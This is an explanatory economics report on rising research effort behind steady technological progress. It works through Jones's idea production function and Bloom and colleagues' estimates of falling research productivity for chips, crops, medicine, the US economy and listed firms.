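# Rising research effort behind steady technological progress, and whether AI changes the pattern

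## How research productivity is defined and measured

Some technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades. Economists who study long-run growth want to know how much research it takes to sustain that rate, and whether the amount changes as the technology advances. Computer chips are the best-known case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort on chips rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the pace of improvement stayed the same. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence, partly to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* is one example.

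### The growth identity

The starting point is a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. The growth rate is the technology's yearly percentage improvement, and research effort is roughly the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise the capacity of a battery by 10% a year, their research productivity is 0.1% a year per researcher. If it later takes 800 researchers to get the same 10%, research productivity has fallen to an eighth of what it was.

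The identity holds by definition, so it cannot show why research productivity falls. The remaining problems may be harder, or laboratories may have started to duplicate each other's work. Economists often express the fall as a half-life, the number of years it takes research productivity to halve. A decline of 5% a year gives a half-life of about 14 years.

Ideas have no natural unit, so the identity depends on choosing one. Bloom and colleagues follow earlier growth models and count an idea as a proportional improvement, which means a steady flow of ideas gives steady percentage growth. They call this "just a convenient definition" and concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Under this definition, a team of constant size that improves a technology from 100 to 110 to 120 to 130 in successive years shows falling research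 productivity, because the percentage gain slips from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3% even though the absolute gain stays the same. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why percentages should be the benchmark at all.

### Why spending is divided by a wage

Companies usually report what they spend on research, but much less often how many people worked on a given technology. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide each year's spending by that year's wage for skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

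Adjusting research spending with a price index, the more familiar way to remove inflation, overstates growth in research effort because wages in a growing economy rise faster than prices. If a laboratory employs the same 100 researchers for 35 years and their wages rise 2% a year faster than prices, its inflation-adjusted budget doubles. An analyst who used a price index would therefore record a doubling of research effort. If the technology had improved at a constant rate throughout, the analyst would also record a halving of research productivity, although the same number of people had been producing the same percentage gains.

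The wage is the right divisor for research spending, even though much of that spending goes on equipment and materials. The reasoning comes from economists' "lab equipment" models. In the simplest, the absolute yearly improvement in technology is proportional to research spending, adjusted for inflation. Better technology makes the economy richer, so if research keeps a constant share of income, spending rises in step with technology and percentage growth stays constant. Dividing that constant growth rate by ever-larger spending would show a meaningless decline in research productivity. But wages also rise in step with technology, so spending divided by wages stays flat, and so does measured research productivity. The method therefore tests whether a constant number of people can sustain constant percentage growth.

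The wage adjustment also partly accounts for differences in talent. If laboratories hire the most able people first, later recruits earn less and add less to spending, so each counts as less than one full researcher. Even after this correction, the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods.

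Bloom and colleagues measure wages by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The series would then understate how fast pay has risen for a graduate of given ability, and dividing research spending by it would overstate the growth of research effort. Income per person for the whole economy is also a valid divisor under the theory.

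### The older assumption

In the growth models of the early 1990s, notably those of Paul Romer (1990) and of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992), research productivity does not change. With A for the level of technology and S for research effort, the assumption is:

growth of A = α · S

Here α is constant, so if 100 researchers produce 2% growth this year, 100 researchers will produce 2% growth in every later year. This is a strong assumption. When the technology is twice as advanced, the same team has to add twice as much to it each year in absolute terms, so past discoveries must raise researchers' absolute output in exact proportion to the level of technology.

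Economists found the assumption convenient. It implies that a subsidy that permanently increases the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. But the Stanford economist Charles Jones (1998) sets out an awkward implication in *Growth*. If population grows and a constant share of people do research, the number of researchers grows exponentially, so the growth rate of income per person must also grow exponentially.

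### Jones's revision

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that this prediction does not fit the record of industrialised economies, and had proposed a modified version of Romer's model. At its centre is an idea production function, an equation that gives the pace of improvement for any amount of research effort and any level of technology already reached:

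growth of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of the technology, for example transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. For a whole economy it is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.
- **S** is research effort, measured as above.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant that sets the scale. It depends on the units of A and S.
- **λ** (lambda) stands for duplication, the extent to which extra researchers working at the same time add to progress.
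- **β** (beta) stands for depletion, also known as fishing out. It measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the technology advances.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvement. If λ is 0.75, doubling their number raises the pace by only about 68%, because some of them pursue the same discovery. Values above 1 are possible in principle, since researchers can help one another. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main calculations. Economists have not agreed on a value, and the wage divisor already accounts for some of the loss from hiring less talented people. Bloom and colleagues expect the loss to be smaller when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year.

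Depletion depends on how advanced the technology already is. If β is 0.5, a technology that is four times as advanced improves half as fast for the same effort, since 4 to the power −0.5 is one half. If β is zero, the technology's level doesn't affect how fast it improves, and if λ is also 1, the equation reduces to Romer's.

When β is positive, researchers may still achieve as much as before, or more, in absolute terms. The absolute yearly gain is the percentage gain multiplied by A, so it is proportional to A^(1−β) for the same team. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help the team add more each year than it used to, but not enough to keep the percentage gain from falling. At β = 1 the team adds the same amount every year, and above 1 its absolute gains shrink too. Older papers use φ (phi) for the exponent 1 − β. Jones (2022) explains the two notations in *The Past and Future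 of Economic Growth* and uses both in his own work.

In the equation, depletion depends on progress already made rather than on elapsed time, so a field that advances quickly uses up its easier improvements quickly. Suppose two technologies both have β = 0.5 and λ = 1, but one improves by 10% a year and the other by 40%. Research productivity falls by about 5% a year in the first and about 20% a year in the second. A short half-life is therefore poor evidence of a high β unless one also knows how fast the technology was improving.

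### How fast research effort must grow

Suppose the technology grows at a constant rate g. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A is rising by g a year, which pushes the factor A^(−β) down at a rate of βg. The other changing factor, S^λ, has to rise at the same rate to compensate. If research effort grows at rate s, then S^λ grows at λs. Setting λs equal to βg gives

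s = βg/λ

Steady technological growth at rate g therefore requires research effort to grow at rate βg/λ. Conversely, if research effort grows at a given rate, technology growth settles at λ/β times that rate. Jones uses the equation in this second form, with population growth driving the long-run growth of the research workforce.

For a hypothetical technology to keep improving by 10% a year, with β = 0.5 and λ = 1, research effort must grow by 0.5 × 10% = 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years. In those 14 years the technology becomes four times as good, and depletion halves the percentage improvement each researcher contributes, so it takes twice as many researchers to maintain the 10% rate. If λ were 0.5, effort would have to grow by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years.

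The table shows this technology starting at a level of 1 with 100 researchers, alongside a case in which the number of researchers stays at 100. Growth compounds continuously, and the figures are rounded.

| Year | Researchers needed for 10% growth | Level reached at 10% growth | Level reached with 100 researchers | Growth rate with 100 researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
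| 14 | 200 | 4 | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 28 | 400 | 16 | 5.7 | 4.2% |
| 42 | 800 | 64 | 9.5 | 3.2% |

With a fixed workforce, progress continues but its percentage rate falls. If growth starts at g₀, the rate after t years is g₀/(1 + βg₀t). In the example, it halves to 5% after 20 years and approaches zero without reaching it. The technology still improves without limit in this model. In year 20, the 100 researchers add twice as much per year in absolute terms as they did at the start, but the technology is four times as advanced, so the percentage rate is half what it was.

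Growth also declines after a single, permanent increase in the workforce. Doubling the team from 100 to 200 at the outset raises growth from 10% to 20%, but the rate then falls again. Eventually, the technology is nearly four times as advanced as it would have been with 100 people, but it grows at almost the same percentage rate. A one-off expansion of research thus raises the level of technology permanently but its growth rate only temporarily, whereas in Romer's model the growth rate would have stayed twice as high forever.

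### The return to research effort

The return to research effort, r = λ/β, is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, r = 1/0.5 = 2, so the technology doubles twice each time cumulative effort doubles.

The reason for counting cumulative effort is easiest to see when λ is 1. The equation then implies that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's research effort, so A^β is proportional to the total effort to date. Doubling that total doubles A^β, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β). When λ is below 1, the timing of the work also matters, because more effort goes to waste in years with more research. The definition still holds if effort grows at a steady rate.

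The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is reliable only if both have been growing steadily for some time. It also gives only the ratio λ/β, so estimating β from steady growth requires assuming a value for λ. For example, β = 0.5 with λ = 1 gives the same r as β = 0.25 with λ = 0.5. Erdil and colleagues describe more elaborate statistical methods, some of which allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps in progress. These methods need a measure of effort that helps explain changes in the pace of progress, but often none of the available measures fits significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

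The estimate also depends on how one measures the technology. An engineer could count a chip's transistors per millimetre along an edge or per square millimetre of surface. The second number is the square of the first, so it grows about twice as fast, and the same history of research gives an r twice as large. Comparisons of r or β between technologies are therefore reliable only to the extent that the technologies are measured in comparable ways.

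Measured research effort also depends on whose research is counted. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues point out that one could make a case for counting only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Effort also appears to rise more than it did if the records leave out many of the first laboratories but few of the later ones. Uncounted help from neighbouring fields biases the calculation of Bloom and colleagues in the other direction. A discovery in materials science that improves chips raises measured research productivity in chips, because the materials scientists are not counted.

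National totals can also show research productivity falling when it is constant for every single product. In some growth models, the number of products rises along with the number of researchers, so each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore study individual technologies as well as the economy as a whole. They chose technologies for which they could find research figures that matched the improvement in question. They wanted to include the price of artificial light, for which a long historical series exists, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped make light cheaper, and they could not measure all the research involved.

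## Moore's law: 18 times the research effort for the same pace

Computer chips suit this method better than most technologies because transistor counts measure progress clearly and the companies that do much of the research publish their research budgets. Bloom and colleagues made chips the first case study of a single technology in their 2017 working paper. The 18-fold figure also appears in the final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

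### How the study measures progress and effort

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer's central processor doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35% a year compounded continuously, or about 41% from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues tracked the transistor count, rather than computing per watt or the cost of computing, because it is the original and best-known form of the law.

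The authors assume that transistor counts grew by a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring growth for each year, because the counts since 1971 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge talk that Moore's law has slowed ("there always seems to be such discussion!") and argue that a slowdown would only strengthen their result, because more researchers would then have produced less growth. The assumption also means that every change in measured research productivity comes from a change in measured research effort.

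"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, then dividing by the wage of skilled workers. Most of the spending figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts. The list includes Intel and Samsung, as well as firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor that were important in the 1970s but are no longer widely known.

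Many of these companies also sold other products, such as IBM's computers and Toshiba's consumer electronics. To estimate how much of each company's research concerned chips, the authors used the share of its US patents that fell in the semiconductor class, smoothed over time. If a fifth of a company's patents were for semiconductors, they counted a fifth of its research budget.

They applied this correction in two ways. The "narrow" measure uses the patent share for every firm. The "broad" measure uses it only for conglomerates and counts all the research of specialist chip firms. The paper doesn't state which measure its main estimate uses, but the labels in its table suggest the broad one.

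### The main result and its range

On the main estimate, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the pace of improvement is assumed to be constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving about every 10 years. If research productivity had stayed constant, as in the older growth models, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and by 2014 transistor counts would have doubled about every 40 days.

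The size of the decline depends on whose research is counted:

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average change per year | Half-life (years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, conglomerates discounted | 11-fold | −5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates discounted | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |
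| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |

The discounted rows halve the weight of conglomerates, and of newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix that focus on memory chips or chips for televisions and cars. Even these firms' semiconductor patents may have little to do with processors. The discount makes the decline steeper, presumably because conglomerates did a larger share of the industry's research in 1971 than in 2014.

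The choice of wage matters less. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculation with a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster, in case the average graduate has become less able. Research productivity then falls by 5.8% a year, or about 12-fold over the whole period. With income per person in place of the graduate wage, it falls by 5.6% a year, or about 11-fold.

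The main estimate also sets the duplication parameter λ at 1. If λ were 0.75, an 18-fold rise in effort would count as only about a ninefold rise in useful research.

### Why the Intel figure misleads

The rows for Intel and AMD show the most dramatic increases in the table, but they are the least informative. Intel was three years old in 1971 and, by the paper's estimate, did 0.4% of the industry's chip research that year. A company that starts so small and grows into one of the industry's largest will show an enormous rise in research, whatever happens to the industry as a whole.

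Suppose an industry has 1,000 researchers, 4 of them at a new firm. Decades later it has 18,000, of whom 1,400 work at that firm. The industry's research effort has risen 18-fold and the firm's 350-fold. If the technology improved at the same rate throughout, an analyst who looked only at the firm would conclude that research productivity had fallen 350-fold. That overstates the fall, because the firm's four original researchers relied on the findings of the other 996 to make the early progress.

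AMD was also a young company in 1971, so adding its research to Intel's barely changes the result. Erdil and colleagues' warning about counting research too narrowly in young fields applies to both companies.

### Research missed in the early years

The industry total has the same weakness if it leaves out firms that did much of the early work, and the error can be large. In a January 2017 draft of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 78-fold, and the lowest industry-wide figure in their table was 25-fold. They had left out research by AT&T, IBM and other large conglomerates because they hadn't yet worked out how much of it concerned chips. After they used patents to estimate the amount, the main figure fell to 18-fold, and Intel's estimated share of the industry's research in 1971 fell from 2.7% to 0.4%.

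Some early research is probably still missing, such as work at universities and government laboratories, which company accounts don't cover. If those did a larger share of chip research in 1971 than in 2014, the 18-fold figure is too high. But the decline would disappear only if the records missed about 94% of the research done in 1971 and none of that done in 2014.

Uncounted help from other fields is a smaller worry, because it makes a decline harder to find. However, the January draft notes that if chip researchers got more of this help in the 1970s than later, losing it would account for part of the measured decline. The authors knew of no evidence that this had happened.

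### Whether transistor counts are the right measure

Some chip research has goals other than fitting more transistors onto a chip, such as reducing power consumption. If such work has taken up a growing share of research budgets, the calculation compares transistor growth with research that was never meant to produce it. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy calculates that for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of chip research devoted to packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. He doubts that it fell nearly that far.

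Intel's patents are still a reason to take the objection seriously. The share of them in the semiconductor class fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The narrow measure allows for this kind of shift because it counts only the semiconductor share of every firm's research, and it still shows an eightfold decline. The objection could explain that decline only if most of the research that leads to semiconductor patents had also turned to other goals.

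There is a separate question about whether transistor counts are what matters to the people who use chips. Soft Machines' *Eroom’s law strikes again*, a blog post whose title spells Moore backwards, argues that users care about computing power, and that the case for falling research productivity is stronger on that measure. For decades, smaller transistors could also run faster without using more power for a given area of chip, a relationship called Dennard scaling. It broke down in the early 2000s. Transistor counts kept rising, but the computing power of microprocessors grew more slowly:

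| Period | Growth in computing power per year |
|---|---:|
| 1984–2003 | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% |
| 2011–2014 | 9% |

Using research data from Bloom and colleagues, Soft Machines estimates that the research spending needed to double computing power rose by about 18% a year. The estimate is rough because it uses unsmoothed yearly figures and adjusts spending for prices rather than wages, which overstates the growth of research effort. The performance figures cover general-purpose processors and leave out the graphics and AI chips that now do much of the heaviest computing.

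The 2019 appendix includes a third measure, the total factor productivity of the American semiconductor industry. Bloom and colleagues compare its growth with research done five years earlier, to allow time for the research to reach production. Between 1975 and 2011, research productivity fell by 4.6% a year using the faster-growing wage and by 4.4% using income per person. Either rate would halve research productivity about every 15 years, though the decline is slower than for transistor counts under the same wage assumptions.

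### A steep decline with little depletion

Chip designers were making improvements at an exceptional rate even as their research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. At two years per doubling, there were about 21.5 doublings from 1971 to 2014. If the 18-fold rise in effort was spread evenly over them, each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. An industry that started with 100 researchers would need about 114 after one doubling, about 380 after ten, and 1,800 by the end.

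Bloom and colleagues calculate the depletion parameter, β, by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in transistor counts, which gives 7% ÷ 35% = 0.2. The return to research effort, r, is therefore about 5, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort yields about five doublings of the transistor count. They describe this β as the smallest of their cases, although one of their two measures for cotton gives a negative value. For the American economy as a whole, β is above 3.

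Each improvement in chips made the next only slightly harder to find, but the industry made so many improvements in so little time that research productivity fell quickly. The paper emphasises the role of demand. Almost every industry uses chips, so companies found it worth paying for ever more research even as each researcher contributed a smaller percentage gain.

The industry-wide estimates in the table range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold decline, which corresponds to β between about 0.14 and 0.22. With either alternative wage measure, β still rounds to 0.2. Setting λ at 0.75 lowers it to about 0.15.

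The unit of measurement makes more difference. Counting transistors along a chip's edge instead of over its area would double β from 0.2 to 0.4. If progress is measured by total factor productivity, β is 0.3 under both alternative wage measures. Depletion looks mild on each of these measures, but the exact number applies only to transistor counts.

### Chips with the workforce of 1971

The paper doesn't estimate how chips would have developed if the industry had never expanded its research. The rough estimates below are this report's own. They apply the formula for a fixed workforce from the previous section to the paper's figures, assuming that β is 0.2, λ is 1, and research effort stays at its 1971 level.

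Growth starts at 35% a year. After 43 years it has slowed to

35% ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43) = 35% ÷ 4.01 ≈ 9%

The transistor count by then is 4.01^(1/β) = 4.01⁵, or about 1,000, times its starting level. With growth at 35% throughout, the count rises about 3 million-fold. The table compares the two paths, assuming the 18-fold rise in research effort is spread evenly over the period.

| Year | Research effort behind steady growth (1971 = 1) | Transistors with steady growth (1971 = 1) | Transistors with 1971 effort (1971 = 1) | Growth rate with 1971 effort |
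|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1971 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 1981 | 2.0 | 32 | 14 | 21% |
| 1991 | 3.8 | 1,000 | 80 | 15% |
| 2001 | 7.5 | 33,000 | 290 | 11% |
| 2014 | 18 | 3 million | 1,000 | 9% |

If the research workforce had not grown, chips in 2014 would have had about as many transistors as chips actually had in 1991. The count would have doubled about every eight years instead of every two, which is still fast compared with most technologies.

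Over the whole period, the expanding industry did about six times as much research as the fixed workforce would have done, and ended with about 3,000 times as many transistors per chip as that workforce would have achieved. When β is this low, extra research has a large effect on the level of the technology.

The broad conclusion holds for the other industry-wide estimates. If the true decline in research productivity was only eightfold, the 1971 workforce would have achieved a roughly 3,000-fold rise, with growth at 11% in 2014. If the decline was 26-fold, the rise would have been about 750-fold, with growth at 8%. All these figures extend an average relationship to a situation that nobody has observed. The calculation also leaves out, for example, that an industry that stayed small might have designed its chips on much slower computers.

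### Spending and progress in more recent years

Research effort rose unevenly. In Soft Machines' plot of the paper's data, research spending adjusted for prices grows exponentially until about 2000, levels off for roughly a decade and rises again from 2010. Because wages usually grow faster than prices, the number of researchers the money could hire probably grew even less in that decade.

This pause poses a difficulty for the simple model. With β at 0.2, ten years of constant research effort should have cut growth in transistor counts from 35% to about 21% a year. Research takes years to reach production, which could have delayed part of the effect. But the calculation behind the 18-fold figure assumes constant growth instead of measuring it, so it can't show whether growth slowed. Computing power did grow more slowly after 2003, though the end of Dennard scaling would account for at least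 part of that.

Research spending was growing slowly at the end of the period studied. IC Insights (2015), a market research firm, put worldwide spending on chip research at $56.0 billion in 2014, 21% of it by Intel. Spending grew by 0.5% in 2015, to $56.4 billion, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015* (2016). That was the smallest rise since the 2009 downturn, compared with an average of 4.0% a year over the previous ten years. These figures are not adjusted for rising wages, so research effort may well have fallen in 2015.

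The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) reports that American chip firms spent $70.0 billion on research in 2024, more than IC Insights counted for the whole world in 2015. The American total grew about 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2024, or about fivefold overall. If skilled wages rose 3% a year over that period, an illustrative figure, research effort grew about 4.5% a year, or 2.7-fold overall. That is slower than the average of nearly 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. With β at 0.2, effort growing 4.5% a year could in the long run sustain growth in transistor counts of about 22% a year, a doubling roughly every three years.

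The American total, however, is a poor guide to research on fitting more transistors into the same area. It includes spending by "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay others to make them, while progress in fitting in more transistors depends heavily on the manufacturers and their equipment suppliers. Few manufacturers still compete at the leading edge. Soft Machines lists four companies that developed the generation of chips labelled 10 nanometres: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then stopped competing to develop the next generation, 7 nanometres. Of the remaining three, only Intel is American. American research spending could therefore grow quickly because of chip design and software, while research on manufacturing grew at a quite different rate.

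The evidence on the pace of progress is also indirect. By 2011–2014, computing power was growing only 9% a year, and the cost of staying at the leading edge had driven companies out. Neither fact measures how fast transistor counts have risen since 2014. Extending the 18-fold estimate to the present would require those counts and wage-adjusted research spending for the manufacturers, designers and equipment makers in the original study.

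Soft Machines estimates that the next doubling of processor power will cost more than $100 billion, and argues that companies will stop investing once the improvement no longer earns back the cost of the research. Worldwide chip sales have since grown, from $630.5 billion in 2024 to $795.6 billion in 2025. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) cites an industry projection of $1.5 trillion for 2026, with AI as one of the main causes. Sales on that scale can pay for a lot of research, even if each doubling costs more than the last.

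## Crops, medicines and whole economies

Computer chips could be a special case, because demand for them grew fast enough to pay for ever more research. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for crops, medicines, the American economy and listed companies. Other economists have since extended the company analysis to Germany and China. Research productivity fell on almost every measure, but how far it fell depends heavily on which research one counts.

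### Crop yields

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in American corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by yield, the average harvest per acre planted. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The paper smooths out most of the effect of weather and, for each year, takes average growth over the next five. Growth measured this way is about 1.5% a year across the crops.

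Research effort here is public and private American spending on raising each crop's yield, divided by the wage of skilled workers. The narrower measure includes only seed research, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The wider measure adds research on crop protection, mainly herbicides and pesticides. Neither includes research on farm machinery, management or storage. The table covers 1969 to 2009.

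| Crop | Research counted | Rise in research effort | Research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corn | Seeds | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn | Seeds and protection | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | Seeds | 23-fold | fell 19-fold | −7.3% |
| Soybeans | Seeds and protection | 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | Seeds | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | −3.4% |
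| Cotton | Seeds and protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | Seeds | 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold | −6.1% |
| Wheat | Seeds and protection | 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold | −3.3% |

Cotton is the exception because its yield growth sped up. Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so the table also shows how growth changed. Corn effort rose 23-fold while productivity fell 52-fold, so corn yields were growing less than half as fast at the end as at the start. Cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end. On the wider count, cotton research less than doubled, so growth rose more than effort did. The result therefore depends heavily on how slowly cotton yields were growing around 1969, and a different starting year could change it.

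The wider count is also less reliable. Bloom and colleagues had no direct figures for how companies divided crop protection research among crops, so they averaged three related measures, including the shares of pesticide and herbicide sales. For private seed research, they had the split for only eight years between 1960 and 2001 and interpolated the rest.

Yields can also rise because farmers use more fertiliser or water. Total factor productivity (TFP) avoids this problem by counting those inputs, and by this measure research productivity fell more slowly for American farming as a whole. Using the faster-growing wage series from the paper's appendix, it fell by 2.7% a year between 1970 and 2007, a rate that halves it every 26 years. Measured against worldwide rather than American farm research, it fell by 4.5% a year between 1980 and 2010.

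Farm research as a whole grew far less than seed research. The OECD's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* reviews evidence that American farm progress has slowed in both yields and TFP, and lists stagnating research budgets through much of the late 20th century as a possible cause. Virginia Tech's *Global farm productivity growth stalls, raising risks for food and markets* (2025) reports that worldwide farm TFP grew by only 0.76% a year over the past decade, about a third of the 2% needed to meet demand by mid-century. The idea production function predicts a slowdown when research effort stops growing and depletion (β) is positive.

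### Years of life saved

Medicine needs a different yardstick because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues therefore ask whether a constant amount of research can add a constant number of years, instead of a constant percentage. For each disease they calculate

years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

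Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each person who dies of it loses 20 years of life, and the death rate falls by 2% in a year. The gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. The actual gain for all cancers peaked at just over 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and dropped to about 60 in the 2000s.

Spending records rarely separate one disease from another, so the authors measure research effort by counting publications. They count every paper in PubMed, a database of medical research, that carries the keyword for the disease. A narrower count includes only papers that report clinical trials. The cancer figures cover 1975 to 2006, and the heart disease figures cover 1968 to 2011.

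| Disease | Research counted | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cancers | All papers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 |
| All cancers | Clinical trials | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 14 |
| Breast cancer | All papers | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 10 |
| Breast cancer | Clinical trials | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 |
| Heart disease | All papers | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 19 |
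| Heart disease | Clinical trials | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |

For cancer as a whole, research productivity was nearly flat over three decades when measured against all papers, but fell almost fivefold when measured against papers on trials. Trials are closer to treatment, but laboratory work matters too. Papers are also a loose measure of effort. If researchers now publish more of them for the same amount of work, both counts exaggerate the decline.

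Research productivity for both cancer categories rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from about 16 to less than one. The authors conclude that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

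The cancer death rates come from the share of patients over 50 who survive five years after diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis raises that share even if patients die at the same age as before, so wider screening may have contributed to the peak around 1990. The heart disease figures avoid this problem because they use deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64.

### New drugs and Eroom's law

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count the new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, which are medicines that aren't versions of an already approved substance. They measure output by the number of approvals rather than the percentage growth in the stock of drugs. This makes the test more lenient, because 30 approvals a year count as constant output even though they add a shrinking percentage to the total.

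Spending figures come from a survey of the American drug industry that goes back to 1970. The paper reports that research effort rose ninefold and that research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007. Approvals then picked up, and by 2014 research productivity was about a fifth of its 1970 level. The ninefold figure also appears to stop at 2007, because 2018 slides by Bloom and colleagues give a 14.8-fold rise in effort for the whole period. Approvals therefore roughly tripled over that period.

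A simple count of drug approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Only two or three of each year's approvals become commercial successes, so a modest change in the quality of approved drugs could matter more than the change in their number.

Drug researchers already knew the trend as Eroom's law. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Bloom and colleagues' figures give a similar half-life of about 11 years up to 2007, but 20 years over the full period to 2015 because of the recovery after 2007.

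Scannell and colleagues propose four causes. A new drug must improve on the good drugs that already exist, many of them now cheap, which they compare to requiring every new pop song to be better than the Beatles. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety failure and rarely relax the rules again. Companies tended to add staff and money in the hope of beating rivals. The industry also relied too heavily on basic biology and mass screening of molecules, which improved the early steps of research without making a drug much more likely to succeed in patients.

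Only the Beatles problem follows directly from earlier progress, and Scannell and colleagues distinguish even that from running out of easy discoveries. A regulator could in principle reverse its part of the decline, and a company could cut wasteful spending. The drug figures are therefore weaker evidence for depletion than the size of the fall suggests. The turn after 2007 weakens that evidence further. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell wrote with economists and consultants, reported that the long decline had ended around 2010.

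### The American economy

For the whole economy, progress is measured as TFP growth, averaged by decade. Research effort is measured as national investment in "intellectual property products", divided by the skilled wage. Most of that investment is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of the fall comes from rising effort, and slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. The decline paused once, in the 1990s, when TFP growth rebounded faster than research effort rose.

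American growth also draws on research done abroad, which this measure leaves out. Bloom and colleagues report that the number of researchers in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. With broader counts like this one, the decline in research productivity is about as large or larger.

The authors still distrust national data on their own, because a growing number of products can distort the total. Studying chips and crops separately avoids that problem, but it does not rule out that every technology runs into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed both. In that case, overall growth would be no harder to sustain.

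National data can test this. In the extreme case, existing products never improve and all growth comes from new ones. If inventing new products had not become harder, a constant number of researchers could have kept national growth constant. But total factor productivity growth fell by more than 40% even though research effort rose 23-fold.

Research productivity could be constant in an important area only if all the additional research had gone into improving existing products, while the number of people inventing new ones stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues find this implausible. It would mean that the only kind of research that had not become harder also attracted no extra researchers.

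### Listed companies

The case studies cover only fields with good records, so Bloom and colleagues also examined American companies listed on the stock market since 1980. Company accounts don't record ideas, so the researchers used growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. They then compared each firm's average growth and research effort across decades.

Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average across all their samples (rounded to around 10% in the introduction). The estimated declines range from 4.2% to 14.5% a year and are smallest for sales per worker. According to standard theory, sales per worker is a poor measure of a firm's ideas, because a firm with better technology hires more workers until each brings in about as much revenue as a worker elsewhere.

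The authors state that research productivity fell in more than 85% of their sample. That matches the firms they could follow for longer:

| Firms observed for | Number of firms | Share with rising research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two decades | 1,712 | 22% | −13.6% |
| Three decades | 469 | 12% | −11.1% |
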